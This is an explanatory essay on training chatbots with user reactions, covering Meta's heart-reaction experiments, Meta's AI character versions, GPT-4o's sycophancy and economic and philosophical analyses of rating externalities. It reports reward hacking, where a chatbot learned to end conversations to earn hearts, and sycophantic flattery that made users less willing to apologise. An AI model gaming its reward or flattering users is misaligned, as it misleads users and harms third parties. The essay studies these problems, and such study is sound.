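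The smaller rise is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 19%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many.

Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model trained on paid raters' judgments, fell as the weight on hearts rose. The version with the higher weight scored 0.25 points below the original, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters would prefer the original's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point, and by no more at the higher weight than at the lower. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but their figures show losses in both.

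The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

The goodbyes came from users' tendency to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, the version with weight 0.1 answered a greeting by ending the conversation. The version with weight 0.3, which had "Bye! Sending Love!" as a stock phrase, sometimes repeated its farewells when the user typed gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking,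 where a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of the quality the score should measure.

However, the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase. If messages with "bye" still earned twice as many hearts as usual, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase the overall rate by only about 2%. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone and other changes that are harder to recognise as reward hacking. Han and colleagues list no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, but that version gave the strange reply to the greeting, and its share of goodbyes had nearly tripled. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

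The experiment also tested the heart-predictor on chatbots trained to score highly on it, which the earlier comparison of ten versions had not done. Its average scores rose by 18% and 33%, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the margins of error. The predictor therefore forecast fairly well how many hearts a version would get, but its scores did not show that the chatbot would get some of them by ending conversations.

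Han and colleagues favoured the lower weight as a reasonable balance. They also suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores highly for helpfulness. A farewell would then earn the reward when the user wants to leave, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

For more than a year, the team behind Meta's AI characters repeatedly released a model, gathered feedback and retrained it. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions that followed the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains over the version then in use were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people engaged) and 19.4% in depth (how much they engaged).

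Feedback caused only part of this growth. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In version 10, the characters could also send pictures unasked, which helped raise breadth by another 2.1%.

Violations of a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% of answers in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, but general abilities declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, while the Llama model it was built from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Because version 7 was the last before the public launch, the public's reactions cannot have caused these losses, but the focus on engaging conversation may have.

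Only version 12 failed, with breadth barely changing and depth falling by 2.9% in the live test. Before a release, the team gives the new and old models the same prompts and calculates the new model's win rate, which is how often a reward model scores its answer higher. Successful versions usually had a win rate of 50% to 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from contractors, researchers and content specialists.

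Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted. Training had pushed it towards answers unlike those people had judged to train the reward model, so the reward model's high scores for these answers were unreliable. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a wide gap between user and internal traffic, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

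The failure also influenced how the team used thumbs and other user signals. At first sight these looked reliable. In a small study, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation agreed closely with the reward model trained on raters' preferences. But Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on this learns to write long answers at once instead of asking.
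- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The team compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and Han and colleagues' goodbyes have a similar origin.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A reward model can predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes an answer good.
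- A user's satisfaction with earlier messages affects the reaction to the latest one, so the reward model gives credit to the wrong answer.

Many users share all four biases, so more ratings would only reinforce them. Random disagreement was a smaller problem. In one experiment, three raters judged each pair of answers. The team trained some reward models only on unanimous judgments and others on one rater's judgment chosen at random. Both kinds of model were right about 71% of the time on pairs where all three raters agreed, up from 67% before the training.

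Nie and colleagues therefore use the user signals only as extra scores for choosing which answers the next version should imitate. This limits how hard training optimizes for the signals, because the chosen answers come from existing models. The difference from Meta's heart experiment is partly one of degree, since Han and colleagues also picked the best of four answers at each step, but repeated this about 10,000 times.

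The team capped each character's share of the data at 3%, which keeps the fans of one popular character from setting the style of all the others. The published constraints don't include a cap per user, so a person who talks to many characters could still supply a large share of the data.

Technical choices that seem neutral can change whose conversations a chatbot learns from. To find difficult prompts for training, the team first looked for those whose answers scored lowest on average. But long conversations tended to score low whatever their quality, so this method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic prompts. The team then switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score.

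Another bias came from the chatbot's earlier messages. When Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, the average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The reward model could no longer favour emoji, so they attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the style of the conversation histories in its training prompts. A quirk that users once rewarded could therefore persist after the company stops rewarding it.

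### Evidence that user feedback helps

Users often know something the model doesn't, such as whether its code ran or whether it misunderstood the question. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant errors in them, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. The same model wrote the feedback a user might give. Another model then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without the feedback. The team repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from logged conversations.

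| Model and type of error | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

With feedback, the models solved another 9 to 35 cases in every 100. The benefit depended on how much the feedback explained. In a smaller comparison using planted errors, explaining how to fix the answer added 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which gives about as much information as a thumbs-down, added 3 and 10.

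These figures are probably close to the best case. For real complaints, new answers were graded on whether they dealt with the complaint, which is easier for a model that has seen it. Human checkers also agreed with the automatic grading much less often on real complaints than on planted errors. The models used the feedback only to revise one answer and were not trained on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect similar benefits from training but did not test this. The small gain that Kleine Buening and colleagues got from training on follow-up messages offers some support for that expectation.

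Replacing users with AI judges would lose some of this information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real complaints that a model had resolved only with the user's feedback. A strong AI judge, shown the revisions made with and without feedback, picked the successful one in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. It was often swayed by style. The researchers argue that earlier studies underestimated the value of feedback because they relied on such judges.

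Some feedback shouldn't change the chatbot for everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan is being reasonable, but most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the real complaints, it classed only 48% as relevant to all users with the same question. Training on the rest would impose some users' preferences on others.

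*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this sorting before training. It splits each message into parts and assigns each part to one of three groups. Corrections that any good answer must include, such as fixing a factual error, change the chatbot's default behaviour. Preferences that fit only some situations, such as a preference for kitchen analogies, train a second component that decides whether the preference suits the task. Vague or unrelated remarks have no effect. Li and colleagues report strong results on two tests of learning from feedback, one of which uses simulated feedback. The model does the sorting itself, so a wrong judgement about what everyone wants can still affect training.

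Meta's experience also shows the value of reading conversations as well as counting reactions. Its characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model gave higher scores to English replies to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected failures from live conversations and added comparisons that corrected the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. An average over all users could easily have hidden a problem that affected speakers of one language.

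Feedback also has to be recent. A reward model the team trained on raters' judgments up to September 2024 correctly predicted 73% of that month's choices but only 56% to 58% of those in the next three batches of data. In a live test, depth of engagement was 10.6% higher after training on prompts from conversations with the latest version than after training on prompts from older versions.

Users also helped to expose GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days of its release by describing what was wrong. OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem, and users' clicks in the A/B test had favoured the same model. Much of the danger in these cases came from treating approval as proof of quality, and a written complaint is harder to misread that way than a heart or a return visit.

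### What only the companies can know

Outsiders cannot work out from the published accounts how much the thumbs signal contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI's two statements do not give the signal's weight, the number of ratings or the size of the A/B test. Measuring the signal's effect would require repeating the update without it, using OpenAI's training data and models.

Meta published far more, including a failed version and an embarrassing side effect, but it withheld important figures. Han and colleagues redacted the numbers from their graph of predicted and actual hearts. Nie and colleagues define depth only as an aggregate measure of engagement, so a 19.4% gain could mean more messages, more minutes or something else.

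None of these measures shows whether people were better off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study in which OpenAI and MIT looked at this more directly, surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused harm, because people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more. But it means that a company cannot assume users are better off with a version they return to more often.

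Companies can also fail to check for harm. In spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. After releasing GPT-5, it examined a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Only the company could have produced this estimate. The estimate does not show whether any version of the chatbot caused or worsened these problems. Finding that out would require comparing versions.

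Even with full access, engineers may not know what they are rewarding. Han and colleagues point out that researchers define most rewards, but users decide what a heart reaction means. To find out what their chatbot had learned, the team had to read its answers and run software that measures positive tone. They acknowledged that this approach misses subtler changes and does not scale.

Outside researchers are beginning to get more access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. These assessors could find out how user reactions affect a model if they can see the reward signals, how each is weighted, and the A/B test results.

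## Ratings as a cost or benefit to other people

A user who gives a pleasing answer a thumbs-up has already enjoyed it, so the rating's effect on the chatbot matters almost entirely to other people. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that a person's action has for others and that the person has no reason to take into account. Factory smoke is the usual example, because the owner pays for the coal but not for the harm to the neighbours' health. Externalities can also be positive, as when vaccination keeps a person from infecting others.

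In the earlier example with a million raters and strong optimisation, one user's switch to the candid answer lowered the chatbot's chance of flattery by 0.0007 percentage points. If a million people then each ask one such question, about seven of them will get a candid answer instead of a flattering one. Nobody can tell which seven, and the rater is unlikely to be among them.

The people affected include later users of the chatbot, and also people who never use it but have to deal with someone who does.

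### Answers that users like and others pay for

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how much people like flattering advice with how it affects them. The Stanford-led study, published in *Science*, first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, in which people described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had decided that they were, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

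The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model.

After the flattering conversations about real conflicts, participants felt 25% more in the right than after the critical ones, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were about twice as large in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice.

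A thumbs-up would record that the user was satisfied, but not that a friend or colleague was still waiting for an apology. That person had no part in the conversation, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention their point of view. Users are also poorly placed to correct for the effect of flattery, because it was just as strong when the reply had a neutral, machine-like tone or when people knew that an AI had written it.

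The experiments measured only intentions, not whether anyone later apologised, and included only participants living in the United States. The replies either endorsed or criticised the user, with nothing in between, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The only account of each real conflict was the participant's own, and some participants may have been right.

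Cheng and colleagues infer that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing, and that companies have little incentive to stop it because flattery brings users back. They did not train a model on their participants' ratings. OpenAI's April 2025 update fits their account, though the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was only one of several changes in it.

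### Why people may share too much

Economists had analyzed a similar problem with personal data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models an online platform that buys its users' data to predict things about them. Users would prefer the platform to know less, but people resemble one another, so data about one person also reveal something about others.

Suppose the correlation between Ann's and Ben's characteristics is 0.9, and what the platform learns about each person is measured from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Each person's data are a noisy guide to their characteristics. If only Ann shares her data, in the model the platform learns 0.5 about her and 0.405 about Ben. If Ben then shares too, the platform learns only another 0.222 about him, less than half of what it would have learned from his data if Ann had not shared. He has less privacy left to protect, so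 he will accept a lower price. Ann is in the same position once Ben shares. The platform can therefore buy both people's data for less than it would pay for one person's alone.

Now suppose Ann and Ben each value their privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform. It would be best if neither shared, but in the model both do. Together they lose privacy worth 2.51 and receive 0.89 in payment, while the platform gains information worth 1.25. Each chose sensibly given what the other did, but both are worse off than if the market had not existed.

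Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the data market works well if the people who value privacy highly have nothing in common with anyone else. If they resemble other users, people may share too much data, and in some cases people would be better off overall if the market closed. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

Part of this applies to ratings. Once other people's ratings have settled how a chatbot behaves, withholding one's own protects almost nothing, so a small convenience is enough to make a user stop withholding them. The price of users' data is also low. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe free chatbots as an implicit exchange in which users get the service and the company gets the right to train on their data. Of 24 large data deals they documented, only seven paid the people who created the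 material. A rating can also release the whole conversation for training, and the privacy model applies directly to that text.

In the privacy model, Ann's data expose people like her, whereas the rating itself usually helps people like the rater, because the chatbot moves towards what they want too, and hurts people who want something else. In that model, Ben keeps a little privacy by not sharing his data, but a user who prefers candour and never rates an answer lets those who prefer flattery decide how the chatbot behaves.

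The remedies don't transfer well to ratings either. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could remove whatever each person's data reveals about others. Training on ratings depends on that information, because the company wants to use one user's reactions to learn what others will like. Closing the market would mean collecting no feedback, so the company would lose complaints as well as flattery. The model explains why users may give away feedback too easily, but it doesn't imply that there should be less feedback.

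### Careful feedback as a public good

Acemoglu and colleagues argued against a common view among economists that markets lead to too little data sharing. On that view, data make services better for everyone, but the person who supplies them gets only a small part of the benefit. Data are also nonrival, meaning that using them does not use them up.

This older view fits careful feedback well. Suppose a user spends two minutes explaining why a formula in a chatbot's answer is wrong, and the correction later saves 10,000 other people ten seconds each. Together they save about 28 hours, while the user saves ten seconds at most. Someone who counted only their own time would not write the correction. Economists call this a public good. Because people benefit whether or not they contribute, they tend to contribute too little. The loss could be considerable, because in tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues,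 explaining how to fix an answer helped models about three times as much as saying it was wrong.

Many people give feedback without any reward. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users about its feedback buttons, found that the most common motive was to contribute to AI development. But respondents wrote mainly about how well the chatbot performed and much less often about harmful, biased or misleading answers, so there was little feedback about how an answer might affect other people. The interface may have encouraged this, because it collected each person's reaction separately and gave them no way to discuss it with other users or revise it later.

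Recognition might encourage users to give more feedback. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, found that anonymous positive feedback on a single question made the person who asked it more active afterwards and led them to answer more of other people's questions. A chatbot company could similarly tell users when it had acted on a correction, although the experiment did not test chatbot ratings.

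The same set of ratings can contain too many careless approvals and too few checked corrections. Clicking approval takes no effort, and the rater doesn't bear the harm it may do. Checking and correcting an answer takes minutes and mostly benefits others. Paying raters addresses the shortage of corrections, but it means learning from people who aren't using the chatbot for their own purposes.

### The welfare effect of giving a rating more weight

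To reduce the harm, a company would need to know which ratings make other people worse off, and by how much. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this. The marginal alignment externality is the change in people's welfare when one source of feedback, meaning one person's ratings of one pair of answers, gets slightly more weight in training. The version used here averages the change over everyone, including the rater, who has a negligible effect on the average in a large population.

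The formula applies to pooled RLHF, which trains on everyone's ratings together and ignores who gave them. For person *n* and query *z*,

$$\gamma_{n,z} = \big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta_n) - \sigma(\alpha_z^\top\hat\theta)\big)\times\big(\alpha_z^\top\eta\big)$$

Here $\alpha_z$ lists how the two answers differ, for instance in warmth or length, and $\theta_n$ is how much the person cares about each difference. σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, so $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta_n)$ is the probability that this person picks the first answer. The corresponding term with $\hat\theta$ is the probability that the trained chatbot gives that answer.

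The first bracket is therefore the gap between the person's choices and the chatbot's current behaviour. The second is the query's welfare sensitivity, or how much average welfare changes when training pushes the chatbot towards the first answer. If either is zero, the externality is zero. This happens when a rating agrees with what the chatbot already does, so it changes nothing, or when it changes the chatbot but people's gains and losses cancel out.

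Take a single query with one flattering and one candid answer, and set α = 1. For 80% of people, flattery is mildly better (θ = 0.5), and they pick it 62.2% of the time. It does serious harm to the other 20% (θ = −3), who pick it 4.7% of the time. Pooled training matches the overall rate in the ratings:

$$0.8 \times 62.2\% + 0.2 \times 4.7\% = 50.7\%$$

The chatbot flatters slightly more than half the time, but the average of θ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so people would be better off on average with candour. With only one query, η equals this average. The externality is (0.622 − 0.507) × (−0.2) = −0.023 for each source in the majority and (0.047 − 0.507) × (−0.2) = +0.092 for each source in the minority.

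These averages conceal large differences between the two groups:

| Slightly more weight on | Effect on each majority member | Effect on each minority member | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority member's rating | +0.058 | −0.345 | −0.023 |
| A minority member's rating | −0.230 | +1.380 | +0.092 |

(The figures are rates. Moving 1% of the total weight to a majority member's rating would change average welfare by about −0.00023.)

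Weighted by group size, the averages add up to zero: 0.8 × (−0.023) + 0.2 × 0.092 = 0. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this always happens under pooled RLHF, for any number of queries. Training stops adjusting the chatbot when its behaviour matches the ratings as closely as it can, and at that point the deviations in one direction balance those in the other. This balance comes from fitting the data, whether or not people are well served.

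Efficiency, meaning the highest possible average welfare, further requires the externality to be zero for each source in the training data separately. Otherwise the company could raise average welfare by moving weight from sources with a negative effect to sources with a positive one.

In this example, shifting weight to the minority keeps raising total welfare until the majority's ratings have no weight. The chatbot then flatters only 4.7% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin flip between the two answers. By that measure, each minority member gains 1.36 and each majority member loses 0.23. Efficiency depends only on total welfare, but many people would object to ignoring 80% of users, and other ways of combining the ratings would treat the majority better.

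Pooled training looks almost harmless here because the chatbot copies the rate at which people chose flattery, which is only 50.7%. Under the strong optimisation of the earlier example (β = 0.01, starting from even odds), the same small lead would raise flattery to 95%, and each minority member would lose about 1.36. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the general point that the more strongly a model acts on its fitted preferences, the more it helps people who share them and harms people who don't.

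They also applied their framework to real ratings from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers for Community Alignment, a public dataset. Pooled RLHF left some of these people worse off than a random choice between the answers would have. So did a model with the highest average welfare, because the average can be high even when some people are harmed.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula works only if utilities are linear, meaning that a person's total benefit is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Someone who likes one emoji but hates ten does not fit this assumption unless the features include the square of the number of emoji. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding squares changes their results. Adding them improved predictions on both of their measures in only one of four datasets, where people had decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Even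 there, treating preferences as linear would have lost only about 1% of the achievable welfare, compared with 4% on the chatbot ratings.

Estimates of who affects whom are much less reliable. The team randomly split each person's chatbot ratings in half and estimated these effects separately from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, compared with 0.90 for the kidney data, which had about 480 choices per person instead of 57. A company might therefore use this method to learn how much welfare its training loses overall, but it could not tell an ordinary user whom their ratings had harmed.

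The tests also leave out harm that builds up. In the model, welfare is an average over separate queries, so a hundred flattering answers do a hundred times the harm of one. If a single flattering answer is harmless but daily flattery isolates someone from their friends, the formula will miss most of the damage.

A harder problem is that the calculation compares one person's welfare with another's. The average favours candour only because the minority's loss is six times the majority's gain. If the loss were four times the gain (θ = −2), the average would be zero, and if it were any smaller, flattery would be the better policy. The only evidence for the size of the gain and the loss is how often each group chooses flattery. Someone with θ = −2 picks it 12% of the time and someone with θ = −3 about 5% of the time, so the direction of the externality depends on a difference of seven choices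 in 100.

The Bradley–Terry formula is a weak basis for comparing how strongly different people feel, because it treats consistent choices as strong feelings. A person who only mildly prefers the candid answer, but easily recognises it and always picks it, looks the same in the data as a person whom flattery seriously harms. Economists have long argued about whether choices can support such comparisons at all. A company that refuses to make them still has to combine the ratings, and counting each rating equally already implies a comparison between people.

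The formula uses the same θ for what people choose and for what is good for them, but participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair their relationships. Suppose the 20% of users whom flattery harms enjoy it as much as everyone else. All users then pick it 62% of the time, and so does the chatbot. Because everyone's choices match the chatbot's behaviour, every externality is zero and the training looks efficient, even though a fifth of the users suffer serious harm. To detect this harm, a company would need evidence about welfare from outside the ratings, such as surveys or experiments.

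Finally, someone has to decide how much each person's welfare counts. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if certain conditions of rational choice hold and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and in the example everyone counts equally. If each majority member counted for more than one and a half times as much as each minority member, perhaps because the company gave more weight to its heaviest users, flattery would produce the higher total.

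*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the central question for welfare is whose preferences count. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that setting the weights on people's preferences gives power to whoever does it, and they leave open who that should be. They point out that pooled RLHF already weights preferences according to who happens to supply the ratings, so frequent raters count for more, although nobody decided that their welfare matters more.

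### Whether personalised models remove the externality

If the problem is that one chatbot has to serve people who want different things, a company could give each person a different one. In the example, a chatbot trained only on the majority's ratings would flatter its users 62% of the time, and one trained only on the minority's would do so 5% of the time. Average welfare would be 0.32, compared with at most 0.10 for any single chatbot, even one that is always candid. Both groups would be better off, and neither group's ratings would affect the other.

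Separate training also gives up the benefits of other people's ratings. In *Striving for data-model efficiency*, Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022) studied when data from one group make a model worse for another. In one experiment, a model predicted from the text of book reviews whether the reviewer had given five stars. Adding reviews of fantasy novels could make its predictions slightly worse for reviews of history books, and vice versa, mainly when the model already had plenty of reviews from the genre being predicted. When it had fewer, reviews from the other genre tended to help.

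Rolf and colleagues conclude that splitting a model by group is sometimes the right remedy and sometimes wasteful. Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem, which was sometimes worse in models with more layers. Their models were trained to predict a correct answer, not to satisfy preferences, but the trade-off probably applies to ratings too. A large group with distinctive tastes can provide enough feedback to train its own chatbot, but the few people who ask about a rare illness need one that also learns from everyone else's feedback.

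In practice, a personalised chatbot will probably share most of its training with other users' chatbots and adapt to what it can infer about its own user. This can change who bears the externality. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the harm fell mainly on users who resembled the gullible raters, as in the privacy model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Personalisation protected users who differed from those raters.

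Personalisation also doesn't help people outside the conversation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a paper on AI systems that act for a user, argues that aligning a system with one person's goals ignores harm to third parties, such as the friend who is owed an apology. If a chatbot learns that a particular user likes to hear that they were right, it may serve that user's preferences better and leave the friend worse off. Cheng and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same kind of flattery, so they did not measure whether personalised flattery does more damage.

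Some costs may appear only when many people use such systems. In 2023, before the main public chatbots offered this kind of personalisation, Kirk and colleagues warned that reinforcing each user's biases could polarise society, which they described as a negative externality. They also expected a positive externality if more useful chatbots made the workforce more productive. They proposed letting users adapt a chatbot only within limits set by governments and the company. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together, though it concedes that none of the studies it draws on shows that the individual systems were perfectly aligned.

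How much personalisation helps therefore depends on who the ratings make worse off. It works well when users disagree about tone or length, because each can have what they want. But it does nothing for someone who has to live with a user's decisions, because that person's preferences are missing from the ratings however finely the company divides its users.

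## Whether a person who gives one rating shares the blame

When ratings make a chatbot worse for other people, each rater can say that the chatbot would have been practically the same without their rating. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for half a century, mostly using examples such as voting, pollution and eating meat. Much of the argument depends on how small contributions combine, so the excuse may be stronger or weaker for ratings than for eating meat.

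### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) made the best-known argument against the excuse that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference. He imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim and turn a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but ends the day in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer still acts just as wrongly.

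The philosopher Jonathan Glover told a similar story in 1975. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms, until they notice that every lunch consists of 100 beans. Each bandit then takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go hungry again, but because nobody can notice the loss of one bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Glover answered with a Principle of Divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each person has done a hundredth of the harm (Pomona College's *Making No Difference*, 2021).

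Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people. Parfit defends this with an example in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If relief had to be noticeable, 101 pints would relieve the men's thirst no better than 100, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint each would then be no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

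His other explanation is based on what the torturers do together. A member of a group acts wrongly if people would suffer when enough members act the same way and would suffer most if all of them did, and if each member knows this and believes that enough of the others will act.

The two explanations give different answers when only one torturer acts and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. His button has the same effect as before, but he belongs to no group. Parfit was inclined to think that this torturer also acts wrongly, but he preferred to rely on the group explanation because many people disagreed. Four years later he changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are always enough.

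Which explanation is right matters for ratings because users can't see one another's clicks. If the group explanation is right, rewarding flattery is wrong only when enough other people do it too and the rater knows that they do. If a single act can be wrong on its own, other people's ratings matter only because they change the effect of the rater's own.

Ratings also differ from the torturers' switches in how they do harm. In the earlier example with a million raters, changing one rating turned about seven flattering answers in a million into candid ones. The seven people who received them would easily notice the difference if they could see both answers. A rating therefore gives each later user a tiny chance of a noticeable change, whereas a torturer gives each victim a change that is certain but too small to notice. Parfit found small chances easier to defend than unnoticeable effects.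 Someone may doubt that a benefit too small to notice is a benefit at all, but a small chance of a noticeable benefit doesn't raise that doubt. He calculated that a vote with a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a US presidential election can be worth casting, because the result affects 200 million people.

### Small chances and tipping points

*Do I Make a Difference* (Kagan, 2011) applied this reasoning about chances to all such cases. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes the suffering of 25 more birds. For a customer who doesn't know the day's sales, the expected effect is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken's suffering. If that outweighs the pleasure of the meal, the customer should not buy the chicken.

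Kagan argues that cases like the torturers' work in the same way. If the victim is asked about pain, the answer is "no" before the first switch is flipped and "yes" after the last. The answer must therefore change at some switch, at first perhaps only to a hesitant "no". So at least one switch changes how the victim feels, and any torturer's switch might be that one.

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejects this conclusion and holds that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. The line between harmful and harmless may be so vague that no single act crosses it. Gunnemyr, in *Making a vague difference*, also finds problems in Kagan's argument, one version of which assumes that if people can't tell A from B, or B from C, they can't tell A from C. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further and argues there may be no fact about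 whether a single contribution plays any causal role.

No exact rate of flattery makes a chatbot sycophantic, but this vagueness excuses raters less than it excuses torturers, because one can count the changed answers without deciding where sycophancy begins. An objection based on vagueness would have to apply to each answer separately. That is plausible when the change is an extra exclamation mark, but not when it is whether the chatbot tells someone that they owe a friend an apology.

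Companies discard most of their feedback before training, but discarding it at random does not change a rating's expected influence. If a company keeps a random tenth, each rating has a one-in-ten chance of being used and counts about ten times as much if it is. A rating has no expected influence only if a filter always removes ratings of its kind or the company gives them a weight of zero.

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so leaving out one rating might change many answers unpredictably. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses the same possibility for weather. A single car trip might shift a storm, but it is as likely to prevent damage as to cause it, so the expected effects cancel out. The unpredictable effects of a rating cancel out in the same way, but its small push toward the rater's preference remains.

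A launch decision is different because it has a tipping point. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Kagan's calculation often fails in such cases. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever exceed 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should lead to about one more being printed, but the real figure is practically zero. The expected effect depends on how far sales usually are from the tipping point, and customers often know that they are far away. Budolfson argues that waste and slack in the supply chain similarly buffer meat production from individual purchases.

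Suppose a company asks a million users to choose between a flattering and a candid version of its chatbot, and gives the winner to 100 million people. (Real A/B tests compare the reactions of separate groups, but the reasoning is similar.) One more vote decides the matter only if the million votes split exactly in half:

| Support for the flattering version | Chance that one more vote decides | Expected number of people affected |
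|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 1 in 1,250 | 80,000 |
| Anywhere from 45% to 55%, all equally likely | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Known to be 51% | About 1 in 10⁹⁰ | Practically none |

Dividing the 100 million people equally among the voters would give 100 each. The true figure can be hundreds of times higher or practically zero, depending on how close the vote is.

Users in an A/B test don't know the count, or even that they are in a test, so the middle row may seem to describe their position best. Budolfson would reply that they can still know such votes are rarely close to a tie. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published enough to show how close its votes were. Their managers also weigh several measures and can overrule the users. This makes the tipping point less exact but doesn't make one click more likely to reach it.

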